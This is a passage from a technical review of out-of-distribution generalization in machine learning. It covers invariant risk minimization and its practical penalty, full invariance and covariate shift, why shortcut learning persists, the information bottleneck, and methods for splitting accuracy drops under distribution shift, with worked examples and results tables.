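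The conclusion depends on allowing such drastic changes to X₂. If only s varies, the ERM predictor has a lower error than X₁ alone whenever s is above about 0.56. Over all environments with s between 0 and 4, its largest error is 0.84, against 4 for X₁ alone. But if the variance of the noise in X₂ rises from 1 to 100, the ERM predictor's error at s = 1 rises from 0.59 to about 51, while the error of X₁ alone stays at 1. The worst-case argument is therefore good only for people who expect the process behind the spurious features to change a lot.

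This example keeps only the mean of Y given X₁ fixed, which is less than partial invariance requires. Given enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject {X₁} here because the prediction errors have different variances. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the variances to differ because changing noise levels are common in practice and do not alter the best prediction from X₁.

### Invariant risk minimization

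Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, does not search through subsets of given features. It learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into new features, and a classifier w that predicts the label from them. The pair has to solve this problem, where R_e is the average error in environment e:

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

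In the cows and camels example, a representation that keeps the landscape fails the constraint because the best use of the landscape differs between countries. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape can satisfy it. So can one that discards everything, but minimizing the error rules that one out. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, writes the constraint as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), which is partial invariance for a learned representation. This form holds when w can be any function and the error is the usual cross-entropy loss.

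The constraint contains an optimization problem for each environment, which makes the whole thing very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope in some environment is not zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the error there, so the predictor is not optimal in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

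In the linear example, the ERM predictor has a slope of about 0.61 at s = 1 and −0.61 at s = 4. Its predictions are too large for the first environment and too small for the second. ERM allows this because the two slopes cancel, whereas IRMv1 penalizes each separately. The only linear predictors with zero slope in both environments are X₁ and the constant 0, and X₁ has the lower error.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case, in which the inputs may be a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. Suppose there are d inputs and the representation has rank r, meaning it keeps r independent combinations of them. With at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, a representation that is invariant across those environments is invariant across all environments. For 100 inputs and rank 50, this takes 52 training environments. They call the result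 pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments. They could not extend it to nonlinear models. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that under certain conditions, a solution to the original two-level problem also gives the lowest worst-case error.

On Colored MNIST, where the test environment reverses the link between colour and label, Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

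| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test, without IRM being told to ignore colour. But the comparison is biased in IRM's favour. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that IRM's settings, including λ, were chosen using accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not have. When they repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But when they chose among the IRMv1 models using only training data, the chosen model did notably worse in the test than always predicting zero.

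### How many environments does IRM need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label affects both invariant and spurious features, but only its effect on the spurious features changes between environments. With unlimited data and linear predictors, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, its optimal solution uses spurious features.

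Suppose there are two spurious features with noise of variance 1. When the label is 1, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the environments, but their sum averages 4 in both when the label is 1. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments, so the sum looks invariant. Including it also lowers the training error, so IRM's objective favors it. In a new environment where the averages for label 1 are −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 1 for label 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum averages 3 there, and no other combination of the two features would have looked invariant across all three.

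This is a serious problem for images, which may have thousands of spurious features, but it comes from IRM more than from partial invariance. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of the same model and gives a different algorithm, for which the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. ERM and IRM both fail in that model with so few environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) instead recovers the space of invariant features directly. It notes that IRM's guarantees, even with many environments, assume that training finds the global optimum of a highly non-convex problem.

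Kamath and colleagues also show that two environments can be enough when inputs have finitely many possible values and the environments' probabilities are analytic functions (a strict form of smoothness) of some underlying parameters. Ideal IRM, with no restriction on the classifier, then almost always finds the same invariant predictors from two environments as from all of them. Unlike in Rosenfeld's model, there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs, and each is unlikely to look invariant by accident. Two continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and in the example above one of these was bound to fit both environments.

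Rosenfeld and colleagues also have a result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With many spurious features, nearly all the training data falls in the region where the predictor uses only invariant features, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. Data from an environment far from the training ones falls almost entirely outside that region. If the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough in that environment, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

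The construction proves that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. Kamath and colleagues observe that it also relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where the training data was. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap, since both training environments contain red and green versions of every digit. Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded that, without further knowledge, nobody should expect a predictor to work on inputs unlike any in training. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that IRM would extrapolate far beyond its training environments.

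### The gap between IRM and its practical penalty

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, while ideal IRM requires that no other function of the representation predicts better. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether some non-invariant predictors might satisfy the weaker condition, and Kamath and colleagues found some that do.

They reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour. In the original version, where shape mismatches the label 25% of the time, IRMv1 with a very strong penalty correctly uses shape alone. They then lower the mismatch rate for shape to 10% and set the rate for colour to 20% and 25% in the two training environments. Shape is now the better feature everywhere. The test environment again reverses the colours, with a mismatch rate of 90%. Half the mean squared error, with labels coded as 1 and −1, is:

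| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does. Adding environments with other colour mismatch rates does not remove this solution, because the slope for a fixed predictor is a linear function of the mismatch rate, so a predictor with zero slope at two rates has zero slope at all of them. IRMv1 would yield the right predictor only if the average mismatch rate in training were between about 0.29 and 0.71.

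The damage is smaller than it looks in the table. All three trained predictors choose the label that matches the shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in the confidence they assign to that label, and most of all when shape and colour disagree. In experiments with neural networks on the actual pictures, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, so it had no advantage even on a problem designed to suit it.

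*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces the penalty with what it calls a reciprocal objective. It reports a test loss of 0.29 on one variant of Colored MNIST, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 under the same optimization method, 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an ideal predictor. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* addresses the difficult optimization by treating the environments as players in a game and looking for an equilibrium. It reports accuracy similar to or better than the original method's, with much less variation between runs.

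Another objection from Kamath and colleagues applies even to ideal IRM. There may be several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest training error may not be the best in other environments. In their example, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. Another has a loss slightly below 0.47 in all the training environments but almost 0.50 in others, and IRM selects this one. Requiring equal error in every environment would select the first, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which this approach recovers the causal predictor. But the requirement is wrong when noise levels differ between environments. In the linear example, it would rule out the causal predictor, which has an error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

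Finally, exact invariance almost never holds in a finite sample. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues changed the mismatch rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. The strict version of the practical method then predicted 0 for every input. A moderate penalty tolerates such errors, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

### IRM-type methods in 2025 and 2026

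Recent results are good when researchers build the environments so that the shortcut varies, and much less consistent when they use existing environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted spurious cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, the label determined the cue, as in graph (a) of the previous section. In another, a hidden variable affected both the label and the cue, as in graph (c). In the third, the correlation came from selecting which texts to keep. The cue was strongly linked to the label in both training environments, though not equally, and the link was reversed in the test. IRMv1 beat ERM on the test in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data resembling the training set.

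They also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies, but resampled the data to set its strength. Average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8% to 47%, still worse than guessing. In film reviews with actors' names added as cues, a weak penalty changed test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but cut accuracy to 70.4%.

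These experiments trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, and most of the tests completely reversed the shortcut, which is the worst case for ERM. Grunenwald and colleagues describe IRM's earlier results on natural environments as mixed. IRM showed no consistent advantage on the WILDS benchmark, a collection of datasets with real shifts, and a study of natural language inference found little benefit when the environments were ordinary genres of text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) adds that IRM's advantage depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. It also describes an extra constraint for a separate failure of IRM that occurs when the invariant features contain all the information about the label.

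*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* likewise finds that IRM depends on how much the environments differ. In a test with 2,000 samples, IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 61% to 84% as the paper's measure of environment diversity rose from 0 to 0.8. ERM also improved, but by less.

Some newer work changes the demand for strict invariance. Gu and colleagues propose an estimator whose adjustable setting moves it smoothly from the most predictive solution to the causal one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) relies on the user to state in a causal diagram which mechanisms may change, instead of inferring this from the data. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) apply the idea to training one language model on another's reasoning, and note that earlier methods mostly addressed classification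 of images or tables.

Lopez-Paz still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than likelihood but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He blames the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in a label, which lets many different mechanisms fit the data. In his 2026 paper, he sketches an alternative that tests a language model's statements for invariance when the model is used as well as when it is trained.

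## The case for full invariance

In many datasets, a person assigns the label after looking at the input. For example, an annotator decides that a photograph shows a cow and types "cow". The annotator sees only the photograph, so the country it comes from can influence the label only through what the picture shows. The graph is then E → X → Y, and E and Y are independent once we condition on the whole input. If people with the same habits label the pictures from every country, P(Y|X) is the same everywhere, and the countries differ only in their mix of animals and landscapes.

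Full invariance holds even when annotators label blurred animals partly by the background, as in graph (d), because the background is part of what they see. It also holds when labels are wrong in the same way everywhere. If annotators everywhere mistake a certain calf for a dog 10% of the time, that 10% is part of P(Y|X). But annotators must label from the model's input X alone. Someone who labels a dark camera-trap picture after checking the frames before and after it is using information that isn't in X. The argument also covers only labels that come after the input. This excludes the original Colored MNIST, where a program chose the colour to match the label and nobody looked at the coloured picture.

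Statisticians studied this assumption, under the name covariate shift, well before the work on invariant prediction. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira that makes it. The usual remedy is to weight each training example by how common its input is in the new environment relative to training. The weights help a model that is too simple to fit P(Y|X) everywhere, because they make it fit best where the new inputs are. They cannot help with inputs that never occurred in training, because there are no such examples to weight.

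Robey and colleagues argue for full invariance in images of cells. They reason that whether a cell is cancerous should not depend on a hospital's lighting and stains. In their graph, the underlying cell determines the label, and the hospital affects only how the image looks. They also assume, though full invariance does not require it, that the hospital is independent of the cells and their labels, so every hospital has the same share of cancerous cells.

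Robey and colleagues restrict the assumption to problems of this kind, but Ahuja and colleagues claim more generally that in most human-labelled datasets, the invariant features contain all the information about the label that is in the input. For example, people recognize a digit by its shape, whatever its colour. This property is called redundancy, and it implies full invariance. Ahuja and colleagues treat blurred pictures as a rare exception, but these violate only redundancy, not full invariance.

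### Why models still fail

Under full invariance, P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, so a model that learns it in one has learned it for all of them. If annotators label images by the animal alone, for example, P(Y|X) does not depend on the landscape. But models trained on such data still fail. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The hair in the picture determines the label, but most of the blond people are women. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on this task with ERM and tuned the training settings for accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Average accuracy on that measure was still only 72.8%.

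P(Y|X) describes a whole population, but training uses only a sample of it. Some inputs may be missing from the sample. Even if none are missing, many classifiers may fit the sample perfectly, and the training method determines which one we get.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not solve this problem, because under full invariance the whole input already satisfies its constraint. No representation predicts better than the whole input, so IRM's objective does not favor dropping the landscape. If the landscape is redundant, dropping it does not worsen prediction either, so the objective does not favor keeping it. In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues proved that ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor under covariate shift, the mean of Y given X. For large classes of models, the bounds on how much data the two methods need also differ only by a constant.

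Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use d-separation to reach the same conclusion in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*. They call the result fake invariance because a representation can look invariant and still contain redundant spurious features.

### The two-bit example

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features that are each 0 or 1. The invariant feature, say the shape, is 1 in half of the pictures, and the label always equals it. The spurious feature, say the background, equals the shape with a probability that differs between environments but is always above one half. A linear classifier computes the score

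w_inv · x_inv + w_spu · x_spu − (w_inv + w_spu)/2

and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Every classifier with w_inv > |w_spu| labels all four combinations correctly. The table compares one that ignores the background with one that relies on it heavily.

| Shape | Background | Label | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
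| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| 1 | −0.1 (new environment) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.04 |

Both classifiers have zero error in every training environment, so ERM can select either, and both satisfy the IRM constraint if we measure error by the share of mistakes. Even infinitely many training environments would not distinguish them, because each contains the same four combinations in different proportions. The classifiers differ only in the last row, where the background is slightly outside the training range.

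### What a linear classifier can learn

Ahuja and colleagues then analyse a more general linear model. The label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features fall, and it flips with probability q, which is below one half and the same in every environment. No classifier can have an error below q, so the goal is an error of exactly q in every environment. Their theorems assume that data is unlimited and that training exactly minimizes the share of mistakes.

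Their first theorem on this model shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if there is a gap between the two classes in training and new environments may contain invariant features outside the training range. Suppose we describe animals by two measurements of shape. In training, the first is between 1 and 2 for cows and between −2 and −1 for camels, while the second is between −1 and 1 for both. One rule calls an animal a cow if the first measurement is positive. Another calls it a cow if the first measurement plus a tenth of the second is positive. Both rules label every training animal correctly, but they disagree about an animal with measurements 1.5 and −20, and we can't tell from the training data which is right.

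Linear regression does not have this problem because numerical labels determine the slope of a line, which then extends to any input, whereas a class label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. IRM's guarantee for linear regression, described in the previous section, therefore needs no such restriction on the inputs.

Suppose that new environments contain no new values of the invariant features. The results then depend on support overlap, meaning that every feature value in a new environment also occurred in training, perhaps with a different frequency. If this holds for every combination of invariant and spurious features, both ERM and IRM reach the lowest possible error in every environment. Their classifiers may still use the background, like the one with weights 1 and 0.9, but this is harmless because they classify every combination correctly. If new environments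 contain new values of the spurious features, both methods fail, because only classifiers with no weight on those features are safe and neither method specifically selects them.

The theorem does not cover an intermediate case, in which every animal and every landscape appears in training but some combinations do not. If every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, the landscape alone would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could rely on it entirely. Full invariance would hold but would not help, because the training data would not determine P(Y|X) for a cow on sand.

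This support condition resolves an apparent contradiction. Salaudeen and Koyejo sort causal graphs into easy ones, where ERM is enough, and hard ones, where a method has to identify the causal features. Graph (b), with redundant spurious features, is easy, while graph (a) and its variant in which the invariant feature is an effect of the label are hard. They cite Ahuja and colleagues as showing that ERM works "for bounded features" in the easy case. But Ahuja and colleagues list ERM as failing when the invariant features are fully informative.

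Graph (b) is easy because training covers every combination of features that will occur later. Without this coverage, ERM can fail on graph (b) too. Bounded features cannot be the deciding condition, since the theorem assumes them in training both where ERM succeeds and where it fails.

### When every combination occurs in training

Even full coverage is not enough in practice, because real training sets are finite and gradient descent favours some solutions over others. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) removed the usual causes of failure from their tasks and looked for failures that remained. In these tasks, the invariant features determine the label, and their distribution is the same in every environment. The spurious feature has only two values in training and is independent of the invariant features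 given the label.

Their explanation uses margins. An example's margin is the size of its score, positive if the predicted class is correct and negative if it is wrong. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. In the two-bit example, this classifier ignores the background, so ERM should eventually succeed.

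Real images are different because fitting more of them takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Classifying every picture by its invariant features therefore takes large weights. It is cheaper to let the background handle the majority of pictures, where it matches the label, and to use the invariant features for the few exceptions. They call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by invariant features, divided by the size needed to classify all pictures that way. If the background is coded as 1 or −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

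1 − 2√r ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare and r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. When r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

A second problem, called statistical skew, affects even the two-bit example. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so gradient descent increases each feature's weight in proportion to its correlation with the label. If both features are coded as 1 or −1 and the background matches the label 90% of the time, the background's weight initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the shape's. Later steps undo this, but by then the loss is small and the steps are tiny. The background's influence relative to the shape's shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the relative influence reached after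 a thousand steps can take until step one million to halve.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the pictures whose spurious feature matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying pictures doesn't change which classifiers separate the classes or by what margin, but the networks still relied more on the spurious feature.

Puli and colleagues show that a linear classifier can fail badly even when the training data include every combination of label and shortcut. One input is the label itself, another is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are pure noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was 100% on the training data but below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000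 training passes. A small weight on the large shortcut gives most examples a good margin, and the classifier memorizes the exceptions by their noise. Excess parameters do not explain the failure, because the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

They say that ERM learned only the stable feature in Ahuja and colleagues' model because the model had no noise inputs. That fairly describes gradient descent on the two-bit example, but not the general theorem, in which ERM can fail.

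Their remedy is a family of loss functions that discourage very large margins as well as small ones. If all margins are equal and there are more examples than inputs, the classifier in this example must rely on the stable feature alone. One version adds a penalty on the model's squared output. Puli and colleagues tested it on CelebA, on Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and on CivilComments (online comments, where mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity). The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over two runs.

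| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Squared-output penalty, tuned with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| ERM, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared-output penalty, tuned without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Changing only ERM's learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the CelebA figure by more than 20 points. These results are good evidence for the full-invariance view of such datasets, since changes to the training method fix a substantial part of the failure without data from new environments. They do not prove it, because a different loss could also reduce reliance on an informative shortcut.

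Recent theory suggests that margins are only part of the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clusters of examples. The networks learn features associated with large clusters first, and these features keep more influence after training. In a simple case, where the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster containing a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.001, both weights are at least 0.98. The preference for large clusters depends on the variance within clusters. Lim and colleagues show that this preference can persist when the loss controls margins.

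In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a harder rule with no label noise. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, while a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They prove that a two-layer neural network learns the shortcut first. If examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. When the share of these exceptions stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar theorem about early training, for spurious features that are frequent and strong.

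### The information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues propose using an information bottleneck when the spurious features take new values. Among representations that predict the label, the bottleneck favours the one that keeps the least information about the input. They measure this information by entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value. In the two-bit example with a 90% match, the shape has an entropy of 1 bit, and shape and background together have 1.47 bits. The background alone also has 1 bit, but predicting from it gives the wrong label 10% of the time. Of the representations with zero error, the shape alone has the lowest entropy.

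In the general model, ERM and IRM with a bottleneck provably succeed when the invariant features are fully informative and two other conditions hold. New environments may contain any values of the spurious features, but the invariant features must stay within the range seen in training. In the training data, the spurious features must equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus continuous, bounded noise. Any weight on the spurious features then adds this noise to the output, which raises the entropy without reducing the error. Plain ERM and plain IRM fail under the same conditions.

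A bottleneck alone is not enough when the spurious features carry extra information about the label. Suppose the label depends on whether two binary shape features differ, but some labels are wrong, and the background matches the recorded label more often than the shapes do. The bottleneck selects the background because it predicts better with 1 bit than the shapes do with 2. IRM's constraint rules out the background if its match rate differs between environments. For linear regression with informative spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds with or without a bottleneck if there are more than twice as many sufficiently different training environments as input variables. They therefore recommend combining IRM with a bottleneck when it is not known whether the invariant features are fully informative.

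Entropy is hard to compute, so the practical version penalizes the variance of the model's output:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² + γ · Var(Φ) ]

The middle term is the IRMv1 penalty, and setting λ to zero gives ERM with a bottleneck. When the average output is close to zero, the variance nearly equals the average squared output, which Puli and colleagues penalize to control margins. The bottleneck may therefore help partly by evening out the margins, regardless of its effect on information.

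The bottleneck also speeds up learning in the two-bit example. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, with a 90% match and γ = 0.58, plain ERM still has the background's weight at 9% or more of the shape's weight by the time the bottleneck has brought it below 0.1%.

However, a low-entropy feature is not necessarily causal. If every cow in training stood on grass, the landscape would predict the label perfectly and might well take fewer bits to describe than the animal. The bottleneck would then favour the landscape over the animal. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) raises another objection, that a bottleneck can discard informative secondary features that would help in new environments.

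In their paper on fake invariance, Chen and colleagues argue that a bottleneck may fail to remove fake invariant features. They prove that some representation containing such features scores at least as well as the causal and fake invariant features together. But this does not show that it scores better than the causal features alone, which the bottleneck is supposed to find.

### Tests of the bottleneck

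Ahuja and colleagues tested these methods on a set of small artificial problems from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). Example 2 of that set imitates cows and camels. The landscape matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments, and the features that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the landscape. The classification errors were:

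| Training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The test randomly shuffles the landscapes among the animals. A classifier that used only the landscape would have an error of about 0.45 in the first three environments, so IRM seems to have learned little besides the landscape. With six environments, the combined method loses nearly all of its advantage, which weakens the advice to use it by default.

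Every combination of animal and landscape occurs in training, so these errors do not come from missing support. By the theorem on full coverage, ERM should succeed here with unlimited data and perfect training. It more likely fails because using only the tiny animal features requires very large weights, a reason given in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*.

ERM's result also depends on the training set-up. In *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), ERM's error on Example 2 was 0.02 with three environments and zero with five or more, while IRM's stayed at 0.46 or 0.47. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reports a method that matches the best possible predictor on this example with only two environments. The ERM error of 0.42 is therefore weak evidence about ERM in general, but IRM fails in both sets of experiments.

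Ahuja and colleagues also compared the methods on images. Their fully informative version of Colored MNIST has ten classes, one for each digit, and no label noise. Each digit has its own colour, which all pictures have in one training environment and 90% have in the other. The remaining pictures get random colours, as do all test pictures. Terra Incognita is a selection of the camera-trap pictures described in the background section, with one location held out for testing. COCO here means photographed objects on artificially coloured backgrounds. Test accuracies were:

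| Dataset | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully informative | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST fit the theory fairly well. The bottleneck helps when colour is redundant, while IRM hardly improves on ERM. When colour carries extra information, IRM accounts for most of the improvement, and ERM with a bottleneck does no better than guessing. But Ahuja and colleagues describe ERM with a bottleneck as close to the best achievable on fully informative datasets, and its result on the redundant-colour version falls short of that. The bottleneck closed only about 30% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on pictures without the colour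 correlation, which reached 99.0%. In the original version, where colour carries extra information, the improvements also depended on tuning with data from the test environment. Without that data, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%.

COCO is a more direct test of missing support, because the test backgrounds have colours that never occurred in training. The bottleneck added 9 points to ERM's accuracy but left it below one third. On Terra Incognita, the bottleneck added almost 7 points at the held-out location, though this result comes from only three runs. IRM without a bottleneck also beat ERM there, by almost 5 points, although in theory it has no advantage on fully informative data. Ahuja and colleagues had classed both datasets as fully informative because they assumed that the labellers did not need the background.

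## The case that real shifts break both assumptions

Partial and full invariance both exclude graph (e), in which the environment E affects the label Y directly or through a hidden variable U. Critics of the two assumptions think graph (e) is the normal case for data about people. Whether someone earns more than $50,000 or returns to hospital depends on many things that no dataset records, and these differ between places and years. If so, the distribution of Y given any subset of the recorded features changes with the environment.

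For recorded features with value x, the probability of the label in environment e is an average over the unrecorded causes u:

P(Y | x, E = e) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u, E = e) · P(u | x, E = e)

This average changes if the mix of unrecorded causes changes, or if the same causes start to produce different labels.

### Three routes to the label

An unmeasured cause can become more or less common. Suppose 80% of teachers who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, and 40% of other teachers do. If 90% of teachers are fluent in one place and 20% in another, then 76% of teachers in the first place and 48% in the second earn more than $50,000. Pay depends on occupation and language in the same way in both places, but in a dataset that records only occupation, the same job pays differently in the two places. Similarly, in Namkoong's talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*,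 a model predicts employment without using education. P(Y|X) changes between West Virginia and Maryland because education affects employment.

The definition of the label can also change. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which households receive food stamps when each US state sets its own eligibility rules. If one state stops payments at a monthly income of $2,000 and another at $2,500, two identical households with $2,200 get different labels. Even a complete description of the households would not explain the difference, because it comes from the states' rules. Recording practices can have the same effect. A survey that asks about the past year will find more recipients among identical households than one that asks about the past month.

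Finally, a cause can have a different effect in a new environment. Choraria and colleagues mention words whose connotations differ between communities. "Sick" may be praise in one online forum and a complaint in another, so it shifts a review's sentiment in opposite directions.

The boundary between a changed effect and an unmeasured cause is not sharp. For example, good insulation may add more to the price of a house in a cold region than in a warm one. This looks like a changed effect if the data omit climate, but like an ordinary interaction between insulation and climate if they include it. The distinction still matters, because recording more variables helps only if someone can work out which ones to record.

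In all these situations, no single model is best everywhere. In the teacher example, most teachers earn more than $50,000 in the first location and less in the second, so a model that uses only occupation must be wrong about most teachers in one of them.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

To find out how common such changes are, we need to separate them from changes in P(X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the two environments on a shared mix of inputs. Suppose a model predicts income for salaried and self-employed workers. In the source environment, where the model was trained, 80% of workers are salaried, and the error rate is 10% for salaried workers and 30% for the self-employed. In the target environment, 20% are salaried, and the error rates are 10% and 40%.

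| Mix of workers (salaried / self-employed) | Error rates from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20, as in the source | source | 14% |
| 50 / 50, shared | source | 20% |
| 50 / 50, shared | target | 25% |
| 20 / 80, as in the target | target | 34% |

The total increase is 20 points. Moving from the source mix to the shared mix adds 6 points, and moving from the shared mix to the target mix adds 9, so the change in P(X) accounts for 15 points. The other 5 points, 25% of the total, come from the change in error rates while the mix stays fixed, and are due to the change in P(Y|X).

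With many features, the method uses a shared density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities in the source and the target. This shared density is high only where both p and q are high. To estimate it, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which environment an input came from, then give more weight to inputs that this model classifies with low confidence.

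The percentages depend on the choice of shared mix. The part due to P(Y|X) would be 2 points if we compared error rates on the source mix, and 8 points on the target mix. The method also uses only one model's errors, so the measured part is zero if P(Y|X) changes in ways that leave those errors the same on average. A measured part clearly above zero does show that P(Y|X) has changed, provided the weights are accurate enough to make the two groups of inputs comparable.

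### What the method found in tabular data

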